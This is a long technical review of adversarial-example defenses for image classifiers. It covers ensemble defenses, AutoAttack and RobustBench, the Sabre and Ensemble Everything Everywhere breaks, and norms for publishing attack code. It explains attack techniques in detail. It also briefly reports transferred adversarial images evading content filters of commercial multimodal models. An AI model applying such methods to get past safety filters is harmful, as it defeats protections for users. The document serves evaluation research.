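The most promising case is an ensemble whose members are each somewhat robust already. Pang and colleagues tried this by adding their diversity objective to adversarial training with PGD. At ε = 0.02, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.2% under PGD, and from 27.8% to 34.0% under the same attack without the random start. These gains were measured with the same ten-step attacks that overstated the main result, and Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the combined version. They say that some versions of the techniques they studied may improve robustness.

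### Later ensembles and their tests

*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019), which appeared shortly before the attack on Verma and Swami's defense, reported accuracy under white-box attacks up to 17.4 points higher than that defense's on CIFAR-10. This lead is hard to interpret because Verma and Swami's defense turned out to have almost no robustness. The paper also reports that combining its method with adversarial training gives a gain of about 18 points over adversarial training alone, which would be large if it held up under an independent attack. Researchers continued to build ensembles and code-based designs after 2020, including the code-based *Contrastive ECOC* (2025).

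Other defenses choose one member of the ensemble at random for each image. *Adversarial vulnerability of randomized ensembles* (2022) examined pairs of networks trained with BAT. Under an adaptive PGD attack, such a pair looked much more robust than a single adversarially trained network requiring the same amount of computation, but the paper argues that the pair is vulnerable. An averaged loss may again be a poor guide for the attack, because the attacker's chance of success depends on how many members the image fools, not on how confident they are.

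Outside image classification, *CARE* (2024) tested ensembles on computer-security data and concluded that they cannot guarantee robustness and that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple ensemble. It also proposes an ensemble form of adversarial training, which resisted adaptive attacks in its designers' own tests. On images, Ensemble Everything Everywhere combined layers within one network and claimed 72% on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues re-examined that claim in *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024).

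Pang and colleagues' closest successors are GAL, TRS and DVERGE. GAL trains the members so that their gradients point in different directions, and TRS also smooths the loss surface. *DVERGE* (2020) works more like adversarial training. It takes a picture x_s, say of a cat, and changes it slightly so that an inner layer of member j responds as it would to a different picture x, say of a truck. It then trains every other member i to go on answering "cat". *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) writes the objective for member i as

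$$\min_{h^i}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \ne i} L_{CE}\big(h^i(\tilde{x}(h^j, x, x_s)),\, y_{x_s}\big)\Big]$$

where x̃ is the altered picture and y_{x_s} its true label. Ensemble adversarial training also used examples from other networks, but those networks were fixed. In DVERGE each member is both a source of altered pictures and a student of the others, and all of them stay in the ensemble afterward.

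Yu and colleagues tested these three defenses and Ensemble Diversity with an attack built for ensembles. At each step, the attack gives more weight to the members that are easiest to attack, so that opposing gradients no longer cancel. It also uses momentum and aims at several wrong labels. Most of the defenses ended at or near 0% accuracy at ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. This appears to be the broadest independent test of diversity-trained image ensembles. Yu and colleagues released the attack and the trained networks.

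DVERGE did better than the others at a smaller bound. Judging by Yu and colleagues' plots, an ensemble of eight networks kept roughly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, which suggests that training members on one another's adversarial examples adds some robustness. That robustness is modest, since Mądry's single network keeps about 45% at a bound three times as large. In the same plots, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both DVERGE and GAL less than Yu and colleagues' own attack did.

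## AutoAttack and RobustBench: one set of attacks run on many defenses

Tramèr and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of the thirteen defenses they studied, which takes experts a lot of time. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, instead built AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that runs with the same settings on every network. They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' advice on testing could report inflated scores. They thought this happened because no existing test worked reliably unless someone tuned it for each new defense. They blamed PGD's fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss, and the habit of relying on PGD alone.

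### A step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few PGD steps, so an attack with many steps is not necessarily strong. In their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), the tester chooses only the number of steps.

1. Start with a step of 2ε, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range at once.
2. Compute the point z that ordinary PGD would move to, then go three quarters of the way there and add a quarter of the previous move:

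$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big)$$

3. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it too if the last checkpoint left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.
4. After halving, return to the point with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Suppose ε is 8/255 and 15 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. The rule requires at least 17, so the step size drops from 16/255 to 8/255. The attack therefore searches widely at first and more finely later.

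APGD is a modestly stronger attack than PGD. Croce and Hein compared the two on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.84% under the PGD setting that most often performed best, and 54.00% under APGD. A carelessly chosen PGD setting would have done worse.

### A loss that ignores scale

Changing the loss made more difference. Cross-entropy is computed from probabilities, and if a network is extremely confident, the probabilities of the wrong classes round to zero and the gradient disappears. A designer can accidentally cause this by multiplying all the logits by a large number, which doesn't change the network's answers. Defensive distillation had done something similar.

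Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio, or DLR, divides the margin between the right class and its closest rival by another difference between logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If a picture of a cat gets logits of 9 for "cat", 6 for "truck" and 4 for "dog", the loss is −(9 − 6)/(9 − 4) = −0.6. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss at −0.6, but it lowers the softmax probability of "truck" from about 5% to roughly 10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. If the attack instead raises the "truck" logit from 6 to 8, the loss rises to −0.2. The loss becomes positive only when the network gives a wrong answer.

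With the DLR loss, APGD reduced average robust accuracy on the same 43 networks to 48.53%, 5.5 points lower than with cross-entropy. The margin loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack came close on average, at 49.46%, but on one network it left accuracy 21 points higher than DLR did, and it never beat DLR by more than 5 points.

### Four attacks and their combined score

AutoAttack consists of:

- APGD with cross-entropy, one run of 100 steps aimed at any wrong label.
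- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, run against each of nine wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 those are all the wrong labels there are. With more classes, the attack picks the nine that score highest on the original image.
- FAB, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes, looks only at the network's output scores, and stops after 5,000 queries.

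The package counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows the accuracy of some of the CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, with a perturbation bound of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Defense | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
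| Controlling Neural Level Sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one network in this table. FAB left the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All at 79.28%, the same as on clean images, and APGD with cross-entropy barely lowered the accuracy of Controlling Neural Level Sets, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. APGD with DLR was the most dependable. Across all the networks, it was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some network. Combining the results image by image can also improve on the best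 single attack. On Bilateral Adversarial Training, accuracy under the combined attacks is almost two points lower than under FAB alone, because other attacks succeeded on some images that FAB missed.

### What the package found in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Of the 49 networks without random components, 48 scored below their published robust accuracy. The median drop was about four percentage points, so the typical result was only slightly overstated. But 13 networks, about a quarter, dropped by more than 10 points, and eight of those by more than 30.

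The randomized defenses did worse. Croce and Hein attacked them by averaging 20 gradients at each step, as in EOT, and measured lower accuracy than published in all nine tests. In seven, the accuracy was more than 10 points lower.

The comparison is imperfect because some papers had reported accuracy on only part of the test set, and because Croce and Hein retrained some networks when they could not get the originals. Several researchers did not answer their requests for models or had none to share. Defenses whose designers did not share models are probably not the better-tested ones, so the sample may make defenses in general look more robust than they are.

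The single exception is a network whose designers had tested it with 180 restarts of PGD at 200 steps each. They reported 52.81% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack, with much less computation, left 52.84%, so it missed at least three images in 10,000 that the designers' attack had caused the network to misclassify. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack left 44.04%, lower than the 44.71% that outsiders had reached in the public contest by August 2018. On their MNIST network it left 88.50%, and somebody later got the contest network down to 88.00%.

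Croce and Hein did not present AutoAttack as the last word. They wanted it to be the minimum test for any new defense.

### RobustBench and its exclusions

Because AutoAttack is a standard test, it can be used to rank defenses. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard whose organizers run AutoAttack on each submitted network themselves. Earlier contests ended on a fixed date, and RobustML, a site that collected robustness claims and relied on volunteers to attack them, received few attacks. RobustBench covers CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and ImageNet at 4/255, with a separate ranking for L2 changes. Each entry needs a public paper and the network's weights, which the designers may share privately with the organizers.

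It also has to avoid three features:

- Gradients that are zero almost everywhere, as in thermometer encoding. Attacks that do without gradients are weaker, and an attack with BPDA needs someone to choose a suitable stand-in for each defense.
- Randomness when the network classifies an image, as in random resizing and padding. The answer can change from one run to the next, so even the meaning of "robust accuracy" changes.
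- A search or optimization for each image, as in Defense-GAN, because computing gradients through it is very hard or very slow.

The organizers argue that defenses with these features mostly make attacks harder to compute without making the network more robust. The history of the 2018 conference defenses supports this argument. The organizers acknowledge that the rule could bias the ranking and say they would drop it if someone found a reliable standard test for such defenses. Earlier the same year, Croce and Hein had called AutoAttack suitable for randomized defenses. The organizers were more cautious because averaging gradients had not always been enough. The RobustBench software page makes an exception in principle for defenses with mathematical guarantees.

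AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a network that follows all the rules, so the leaderboard has a second column for the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated, and outsiders can submit stronger attacks. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since a black-box attack should cause few additional errors by then. The k-Winners-Take-All defense prompted this check. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 starts instead of one, accuracy on a network with that defense fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues' hand-built attack had reduced accuracy to 0.16% on another network with the same defense.

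### The ranking in April 2026

On April 2, 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. It comes from a 2024 paper on how robustness grows with scale. Mądry and colleagues' network ranked 79th of 99, with 44.04% robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-100 network on April 3 had 42.66%. ImageNet scores have been lower than CIFAR-10 scores even at half the perturbation bound. The one ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested under L∞ in 2020 had 27.6% robust accuracy.

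Most of the leading entries are still adversarially trained networks, and much of the progress has come from larger networks and more training data. The top network trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. A smaller network from the same paper, also trained on 300 million, reached 71.59% robust accuracy.

Two ensembles made the top ten, in sixth and eighth place. Each combines an adversarially trained network with a second network. They have the highest clean accuracy in the table, at 95.19% and 95.23%, but their robust accuracy, at 69.71% and 68.06%, is a little below the 70.69% of the fifth-placed model. That model is a single network with the same architecture as the ensembles' robust member, and it also used 50 million synthetic images. The ensembles seem to trade a little robustness for better accuracy on ordinary pictures, a more modest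 aim than that of the ensembles attacked in 2020.

### Which defenses still stand

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) review the field in an appendix to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* and name two families of defenses that withstand adaptive attacks. One is adversarial training, but they write that it scales poorly with model size, that it lowers accuracy on clean images, and that robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to others. The point about scale presumably concerns computation, because larger networks on the leaderboard are more robust.

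Robust networks lose less clean accuracy than they used to. RobustBench lists one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, whose clean accuracy of 94.78% is about one percentage point higher than that of the most robust network. This comparison understates the loss because the ordinary network is much smaller. *VanillaBench* (2026), which supplies ordinary networks for comparison, finds that the gap has narrowed for recent robust networks but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

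The other family is certified defenses, which come with a proof. Zhang and colleagues discuss randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer, and calculates how much the image would have to change before that answer could change. The guaranteed distance is typically so small that changes people can't see exceed it, and classifying many copies takes a lot of computation.

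Other certified networks are designed to make the proof easier. One CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench is proven robust on 32.24% of the test images and still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy is between those two figures, which differ by 40 images, and if the proof is correct, no future attack will push it below 32.24%. The top network has no such guarantee. However, the certified network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The loss of clean accuracy is much smaller on MNIST, where the most robust network in Croce and Hein's tests was a certified one, with 93.32% proven and 93.96% left after the attack.

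Neither family protects the large commercial models that now accept images from users. Zhang and colleagues used plain PGD to make adversarial images on publicly available models, then transferred them to systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time in tests of identity manipulation and of evading filters for sexual content.

### What a fixed package misses

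Four leaderboard entries show that AutoAttack results can be wrong even about whether a change raises or lowers robustness. Each entry adds a component to an adversarially trained network that is also listed on its own. Three add MeanSparse, an operator inserted after training, and the fourth adds a neural ODE block.

| Addition and dataset | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
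|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the top network, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the fourth-ranked network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the top network, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every addition appears to improve on the original network by one to almost five points under AutoAttack, but ends up slightly below it under the better attack. The better attacks used ordinary methods. The testers ran APGD with BPDA on MeanSparse, and for the ODE block they transferred examples from the original network. Without these extra tests, a MeanSparse network would be in first place. The warning flag would not have helped, because it is not set for any MeanSparse entry.

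AutoAttack is also fixed and public, so designers can keep adjusting a defense until AutoAttack fails on it, without intending to cheat. Croce and colleagues worried about this from the start, which is one reason they ask for adaptive attacks. AutoAttack also did poorly against Ensemble Everything Everywhere, and Yu and colleagues' attack beat it on two diversity-trained ensembles. A defense's high score against AutoAttack is therefore a reason to start on an adaptive attack.

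Some designers do this well. The designers of the sixth-placed ensemble adapted AutoAttack to their defense, which lowered the defense's score from 70.08% to 69.71%. The leaderboard uses the lower figure.

### Backdoor as Probe

An adaptive test run by a defense's own designers is still hard to interpret, as *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) shows. The paper's defense protects CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and can classify images by comparing them with captions. It edits one layer so that the typical shift caused by an attack produces a strong response in a chosen direction. If an image's response p exceeds a threshold τ, the defense repairs the image with three small gradient steps and classifies the result. This raised average accuracy over 16 datasets from 1.0% to 52.3% under ten-step PGD at 1/255.

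For their adaptive attack on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues had PGD raise the classifier's loss and keep the response low at the same time:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f'(x'), y) - \beta\,\max(0,\; p(x') - \tau)$$

Here f′ is the edited model and β sets how much the attack cares about the detector.

| β | Accuracy with the defense | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | 34.0% | 0.1% |
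| 0.1 | 27.2% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 34.7% | 2.6% |

The last row shows a weaker attack, even though it puts the most weight on evading the detector. Suppose an image's response is 3 above the threshold. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, and with β = 1 it is 3, which can easily outweigh the classification loss. PGD then uses its ten steps to evade the detector and causes fewer errors. In the right-hand column, even the undefended model does better at β = 1, which supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

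The figure to quote is therefore 27.2%, which is still only an upper bound. Some images classified correctly under attack at β = 0.1 may have been misclassified at another value, so counting an image as robust only if it withstood all four runs could lower the score. The attack also computes its gradients through the edited model without the repair. An attacker who knows the defense could include the repair by differentiating through its three gradient steps or approximating them with BPDA. More attack steps or restarts might also find more errors.

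The paper's other tests should be read with the same caution. At 4/255, seven attacks on ImageNet left accuracy between 34.6% and 42.4%. All seven figures are too high, because true accuracy can't rise as the bound grows, and it was already at most 27.2% at a smaller bound. Some of the figures are labeled "AutoAttack", which in this paper means only the targeted APGD part of the package. The full package would not establish how robust the defense is, because the repair optimizes each suspicious image, which is one of the three features RobustBench excludes.

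## Sabre and the practice of releasing attack code

An ordinary programming mistake can also spoil a designer's own test. In May 2024, two weeks before the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, Nicholas Carlini reported such a mistake in the tests of Sabre, a defense due to appear there. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) corrected one line of the designers' code, and Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%. The designers then revised the defense several times, and Carlini broke each new version.

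### How Sabre works

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed cleaning each input in two stages before an ordinary classifier labels it. Spectral filtering first splits the input into wave patterns, from broad changes of brightness to fine texture, and removes some of them. A neural network then reconstructs the input from what remains.

A simplified filter shows why this might help. Suppose a row of four pixels has the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The row is an average of 0.5 plus one slow wave of strength 0.3. An attacker who adds 0.03, −0.03, 0.03 and −0.03 creates a fast wave of strength 0.03. A filter that drops every wave weaker than 0.05 removes the attacker's change.

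An attacker who knows about the filter can get around it by adding 0.03, 0.03, −0.03 and −0.03 instead. This change has the same shape as the slow wave and lowers its strength only from 0.3 to 0.27, so the filter does not remove it. Filtering therefore limits which changes reach the classifier, and robustness depends on whether the remaining changes can cause errors.

Diallo and Patras claimed that Sabre was robust to white-box attackers on several kinds of data and closed the gap between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack. That is a bold claim, since the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench still had a gap of 20 percentage points in April 2026.

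### One line of test code

Carlini found clear signs of gradient masking in the published results before he changed any code. In a blog post, Carlini (2024) called the paper's claims "impossible" and tried to teach readers enough to spot the mistakes he thought the reviewers should have caught. Readers can check for some of the usual signs, such as accuracy that rises with the perturbation bound, using only a paper's figures.

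He traced the masking to a bug in the evaluation code. His fix involved BPDA, which replaces a step that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation when the attacker computes gradients. Attacks on Sabre need something like this because the gradient has to pass back through the filter and the reconstruction to reach the image.

In an extreme case, a single line of code returns a gradient of zero for the cleaning stage, and PGD never leaves its starting point. Measured robust accuracy is then almost equal to clean accuracy, which is what a designer hopes to see. A very small gap between the two should therefore make a tester suspect that the attack is faulty.

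Because Carlini changed only the test, the original result and the 0% describe the same defense, and the attack alone accounts for the difference.

### The exchange with the designers

Diallo and Patras responded by adding a component that their paper had not described. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, the revised code contained a second bug, and changing one more line reduced robust accuracy to below baseline.

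The designers were preparing a fix for this attack too, but Carlini did not yet have it when he published on May 6. He wrote that he could not wait because the conference was two weeks away, and he promised to analyze any changes. The changes arrived after the first version of his paper was online. On May 27, he reported that disabling one line of code during the attack brought accuracy back to 0%. By the final version of his paper, on July 1, he had broken four versions of the code.

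An attacker may compute an adversarial example in any way, including on a copy of the defense with part of it disabled, as long as the example then fools the complete defense. Disabling that part would be cheating if Carlini had then measured the accuracy of the weakened defense. This method is cruder than BPDA and had worked far worse against thermometer encoding. If it is enough to break a defense, the disabled step was adding very little robustness.

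The later versions are best judged as new defenses, because a component that is absent from the paper can't support the paper's results and needs its own evaluation. The repeated failures suggest that the designers made each repair to stop the attack they had just seen, which is much easier than stopping attacks they haven't seen.

Publishing before the third version arrived was risky, because if that version had withstood attack, readers would have seen the refutation three weeks before a working repair. But the refutation of the original code did not depend on any later version, and the conference audience was about to hear the original claims. Carlini was right to publish then, mainly because he kept the result for the original code separate from the results for the repairs and updated both the post and the paper.

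### What each release lets others check

Diallo and Patras made the quick refutation possible by releasing their code. If they had released only the paper, Carlini would have had to build his own copy of Sabre, and breaking it would have left doubt about whether the original was also vulnerable. Carlini had faced this problem before. He and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they attacked in 2017. In 2018, he and Athalye attacked a faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning, and the error took more than two years to correct.

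Released test code also shows how the designers measured the accuracy they published. An outsider can run the code, confirm the result, change one thing and run it again. A strong attack written from scratch can show that the published accuracy is too high, but only the original test shows why. In Sabre's case the reason was a bug, which a description of the attack in the paper would probably not have revealed.

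Releasing a defense's trained weights removes another source of doubt, because training the same design twice gives somewhat different networks, and an outsider's copy may be weaker than the original. This works only if the released weights produced the published figures. The weights released for adversarial logit pairing did not, so the attack broke the released network but left the paper's 27.9% figure unverified.

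The designers can then use the attack code to check that the attack targets the complete defense, stays within the permitted bound and starts from images that the defense had labeled correctly. They can also run it on a repaired version of the defense, as Xu and colleagues did when they used He and colleagues' code to test feature squeezing with a stricter threshold. A third party can repeat either side's work without asking anyone. Attack code may also have bugs, as the code for the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere did.

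Publishing the adversarial images is the simplest proof that an attack works, because a skeptic can check them without the attack code. The public contests on Mądry's networks worked this way. But the images have to be stored precisely. With a bound of 0.031, a pixel value may change by 7.9 on the 0–255 scale. An ordinary image file stores only whole numbers, so a change of 7.9 is rounded to 8 and exceeds the bound. Images are also less useful against a randomized defense, where one wrong answer may be chance, or against a retrained network, where they amount to a transfer attack.

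### The attacker's side of the practice

Careful attackers of published defenses have come to follow similar practices, though no authority sets rules for them. They test a defense under its own threat model, tell its designers before publishing, and release enough for others to repeat the attack.

The team that attacked thirteen defenses in 2020 released its attack code and contacted the designers of every defense. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks were effective. An acknowledgment is useful evidence because designers know their defense best and have a strong reason to look for mistakes in the attack. It isn't proof, though, and valid adversarial examples still show that a defense fails even if its designers refuse to acknowledge it.

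Contacting a defense's designers before publishing an attack also reveals misunderstandings. The designers may say that they released a different network from the one in the paper, or that they never meant their detector as a defense. If the attacker publishes such a reply, readers can decide whether it answers the attack or only narrows the claim made for the defense. Carlini printed Diallo and Patras's reply word for word in the final version of his paper.

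In 2020 the designers of a defense accepted at CCS, another security conference, privately shared their unpublished code with Carlini. Carlini (2020), in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, explains that he started recording his terminal before he opened the code, and he put the whole session, about two and a half hours long, online. He usually wrote a short paper on each defense he broke and moved on, but he thought this taught readers little. Finished attack code has the same shortcoming, because it contains the idea that worked but not the failed attempts or the reasons for choosing that idea.

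### The 2019 guidelines

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the source of many of the tests for gradient masking, is also the field's main written statement of defense designers' obligations to their readers. Its nine authors include Mądry, as well as people who had worked on defenses and people who had attacked them. Papernot had proposed defensive distillation, Kurakin and Goodfellow had worked on adversarial logit pairing, and Athalye and Carlini had attacked published defenses.

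The checklist sorts its items roughly into severe flaws, common pitfalls and pitfalls that matter only in special cases. For the most serious group, Carlini and colleagues ask designers to:

- state a precise threat model;
- attack the defense with adaptive attacks;
- release the source code and the trained models;
- report accuracy on clean inputs as well;
- run basic sanity tests, such as checking that more attack steps and larger bounds do not raise accuracy.

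Releasing code is therefore part of a sound evaluation, as are adaptive attacks. A designer can follow every other recommendation in good faith and still make a mistake in the code that implements it, which fits what happened to Sabre.

A defense can be sound without satisfying the whole list. Carlini and colleagues note that some of the strongest defenses then known, such as Mądry's, did not meet every item. They dated the list February 18, 2019, and put it in a public repository so that they could revise it when researchers found new flaws.

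Conferences have only partly adopted the recommendation on code. NeurIPS asks researchers whether their paper gives open access to code, but it accepts "no" as an answer and forbids reviewers to reject a paper just for leaving code out, unless the code is central to the contribution. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024), a paper on improving robustness with less computation, gives the answer "not applicable" in its checklist, although NeurIPS reserves that answer for papers whose experiments need no code. The checklist explains that the architecture and weights will go to RobustBench and become public once the results are certified there. An outside evaluation before release is better than none, but until the release nobody else can look for bugs.

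### A public list of claims

Robust ML, the site that relied on volunteers to attack published defenses, lists white-box defenses that have open code, along with other people's open analyses of them. Each entry gives the dataset, the threat model, the accuracy on clean images and the claim. Anyone can submit a defense or an analysis.

An attack is easier to judge when the threat model is listed beside the defense's claim. The entry for defensive distillation on MNIST sets a limit of 112 changed pixels, about 14% of the image, and lists the claim that attacks succeed only 0.45% of the time. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 4.7% of the pixels on average, or about 37, so a typical example was well within the limit.

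The list also makes extraordinary claims easy to notice. *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, a preprint on Robust ML, claims 88.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 92.55% on clean images. On ImageNet at the same bound, it claims a loss of only 1.26 points, from 77.32% to 76.06%. In April 2026, no CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench came within 14 points of the preprint's 88.41%. The comparison doesn't prove the claim wrong, but it is a reason for attackers to test this defense first.

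Robust ML also has a small Python package that lets designers write a threat model as code. The code compares the original image with the changed one and checks whether the change is allowed, so attacker and defender can't disagree about what "0.031" means. Readers of the 2018 conference papers could still disagree when the same figure appears in two different units.

Few volunteers wrote analyses, but defenses like Sabre still need them. Evaluating Sabre's filtering and reconstruction takes human judgment, which RobustBench's fixed package of attacks can't provide.

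### Objections to publishing attacks

Public attack code may help people who want to do harm. For most defenses in this literature the danger is small, because they protect research models on MNIST or CIFAR-10 that nobody relies on. The techniques are also mostly public already. The attacks of 2020 used only well-known methods, and an attacker who wanted to defeat Sabre would have needed to correct only one line of code. Keeping such an attack secret would mainly mislead people considering the defense. Carlini and colleagues add that some researchers study adversarial examples to measure worst-case behavior or progress toward human abilities, in which case no attacker would gain from the code.

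The objection is stronger when a defense protects a working product. In 2026, plain PGD computed on publicly available models was enough to fool large commercial systems, so published methods carry over to real targets. For such products, it makes sense to follow the usual practice in computer security of telling the vendor, allowing time for a repair, and then publishing. An academic paper has no comparable repair to wait for, and other researchers may build on its claim while it stays in print.

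Designers complain that breaks attract more attention than repairs. "One line of code breaks Sabre" is a memorable result, while a repair takes longer to test and is harder to summarize, and few people read the second version of a paper. Releasing code can also put designers at a disadvantage, since a defense with public code is much easier to break than one whose designers released nothing.

This is partly right, especially the last part. An attacker who picks only defenses with public code will mostly refute the work of the designers who behaved best. But the field as a whole probably does not reward attackers more than defenders, since far more papers propose defenses than re-test them. Refuted claims also keep circulating. For example, an automated review on a third-party page about the Sabre talk calls the defense "genuinely impactful and well-engineered" and does not mention the attacks.

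Attackers can reduce the unfairness by including the designers' reply in their papers, updating those papers when a repair appears, and correcting their own errors as prominently as they announced the break. Conferences could do more by requiring everyone to release code, so that the designers who already do so are no longer the only ones taking the risk.

The most practical concern is that designers can download public attack code, run it on a new defense it was never meant for, and report the attack's failure as robustness. Carlini wrote in a 2020 essay that evaluations had arguably improved, because researchers at least tried to attack their defenses, but that they still almost always did it incorrectly. He also complained that researchers feel pushed to claim strong results under every threat model, and said he would rather see incremental work than groundbreaking claims that are plainly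 wrong.

Published code can't prevent this kind of misuse. Athalye and colleagues described BPDA and released their attack code six years before the Sabre paper, but Diallo and Patras's test still produced a false result. Even a correct copy of an old attack may be a poor choice, because software packages differ in how well they implement the same method. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attributes unreliable tests partly to unverified implementations, mismatched models and unequal amounts of computation. Its benchmark, AttackBench, runs existing implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions and ranks them, so testers can at least start from a good one.

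Old attack code is still worth running because it can break a new defense in an afternoon. If it doesn't, the defense's designers still need to write their own attack.

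## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: an overstated defense and a faulty first attack

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defense that appeared to match the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. Three months later, in November 2024, four researchers including Carlini and Tramèr reported that they had reduced its accuracy to almost nothing. But a mistake in their code had allowed much larger changes to the images than the stated bound, as one of the defense's designers discovered within three weeks. The corrected attack left 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, which is far below what the paper had claimed but well above what the first attack had reported.

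### Blurred copies and inner layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took their idea from human vision. Human eyes constantly make small movements, and most of the visual field is blurry, so the brain never has to classify a single sharp, still frame. The defense imitates this by making four copies of a 32 × 32 image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarging them all to the original size. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it randomly by up to three pixels, and makes small random changes to its contrast and color. It then stacks the copies into one input with 12 color channels instead of three, and a single network classifies the stack.

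Fort and Lakshminarayanan built the network from a ResNet152, a 152-layer model already trained on ImageNet. They replaced its first and last layers and trained it briefly on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 at a low learning rate.

They also let the inner layers contribute to the answer by training a small linear classifier on top of each one. When they attacked only the network's final output, so that it labeled a dog as a car, most of these inner classifiers still chose "dog", and the probability of "car" rose only in the last few layers. Attacks on an early layer hardly affected the late ones. This suggested making an ensemble from the layers of one network, which they call a self-ensemble.

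But each of those attacks targeted one layer. An attacker who knows about the self-ensemble would attack all the layers together. As with He and colleagues' three detectors, a joint attack doesn't depend on adversarial examples transferring from one member of the ensemble to another.

### How CrossMax combines the layers

If the defense averaged the layers' logits, an attacker could raise one layer's logit for the wrong class so high that it dominated the average. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore designed CrossMax, which they compare to a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Let Z be a table of logits with one row for each layer n and one column for each class c.

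1. From each row, subtract the row's largest value, so that no layer can dominate by using larger numbers:

$$\hat{Z}_{n,c} = Z_{n,c} - \max_{c'} Z_{n,c'}$$

2. From each column, subtract the column's largest value, so that no class can dominate because of one enthusiastic layer:

$$\tilde{Z}_{n,c} = \hat{Z}_{n,c} - \max_{n'} \hat{Z}_{n',c}$$

3. For each class, take the k-th highest value in its column as the final score. The class with the highest final score wins.

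Suppose there are three layers and three classes, and k is 2. Class 1 has the highest score in the first two layers, and an attacker has given class 2 by far the highest score in the third.

| | Original logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −2 |
| Layer 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Layer 3 | 0, 9, 1 | −9, 0, −8 | −9, 0, −5 |

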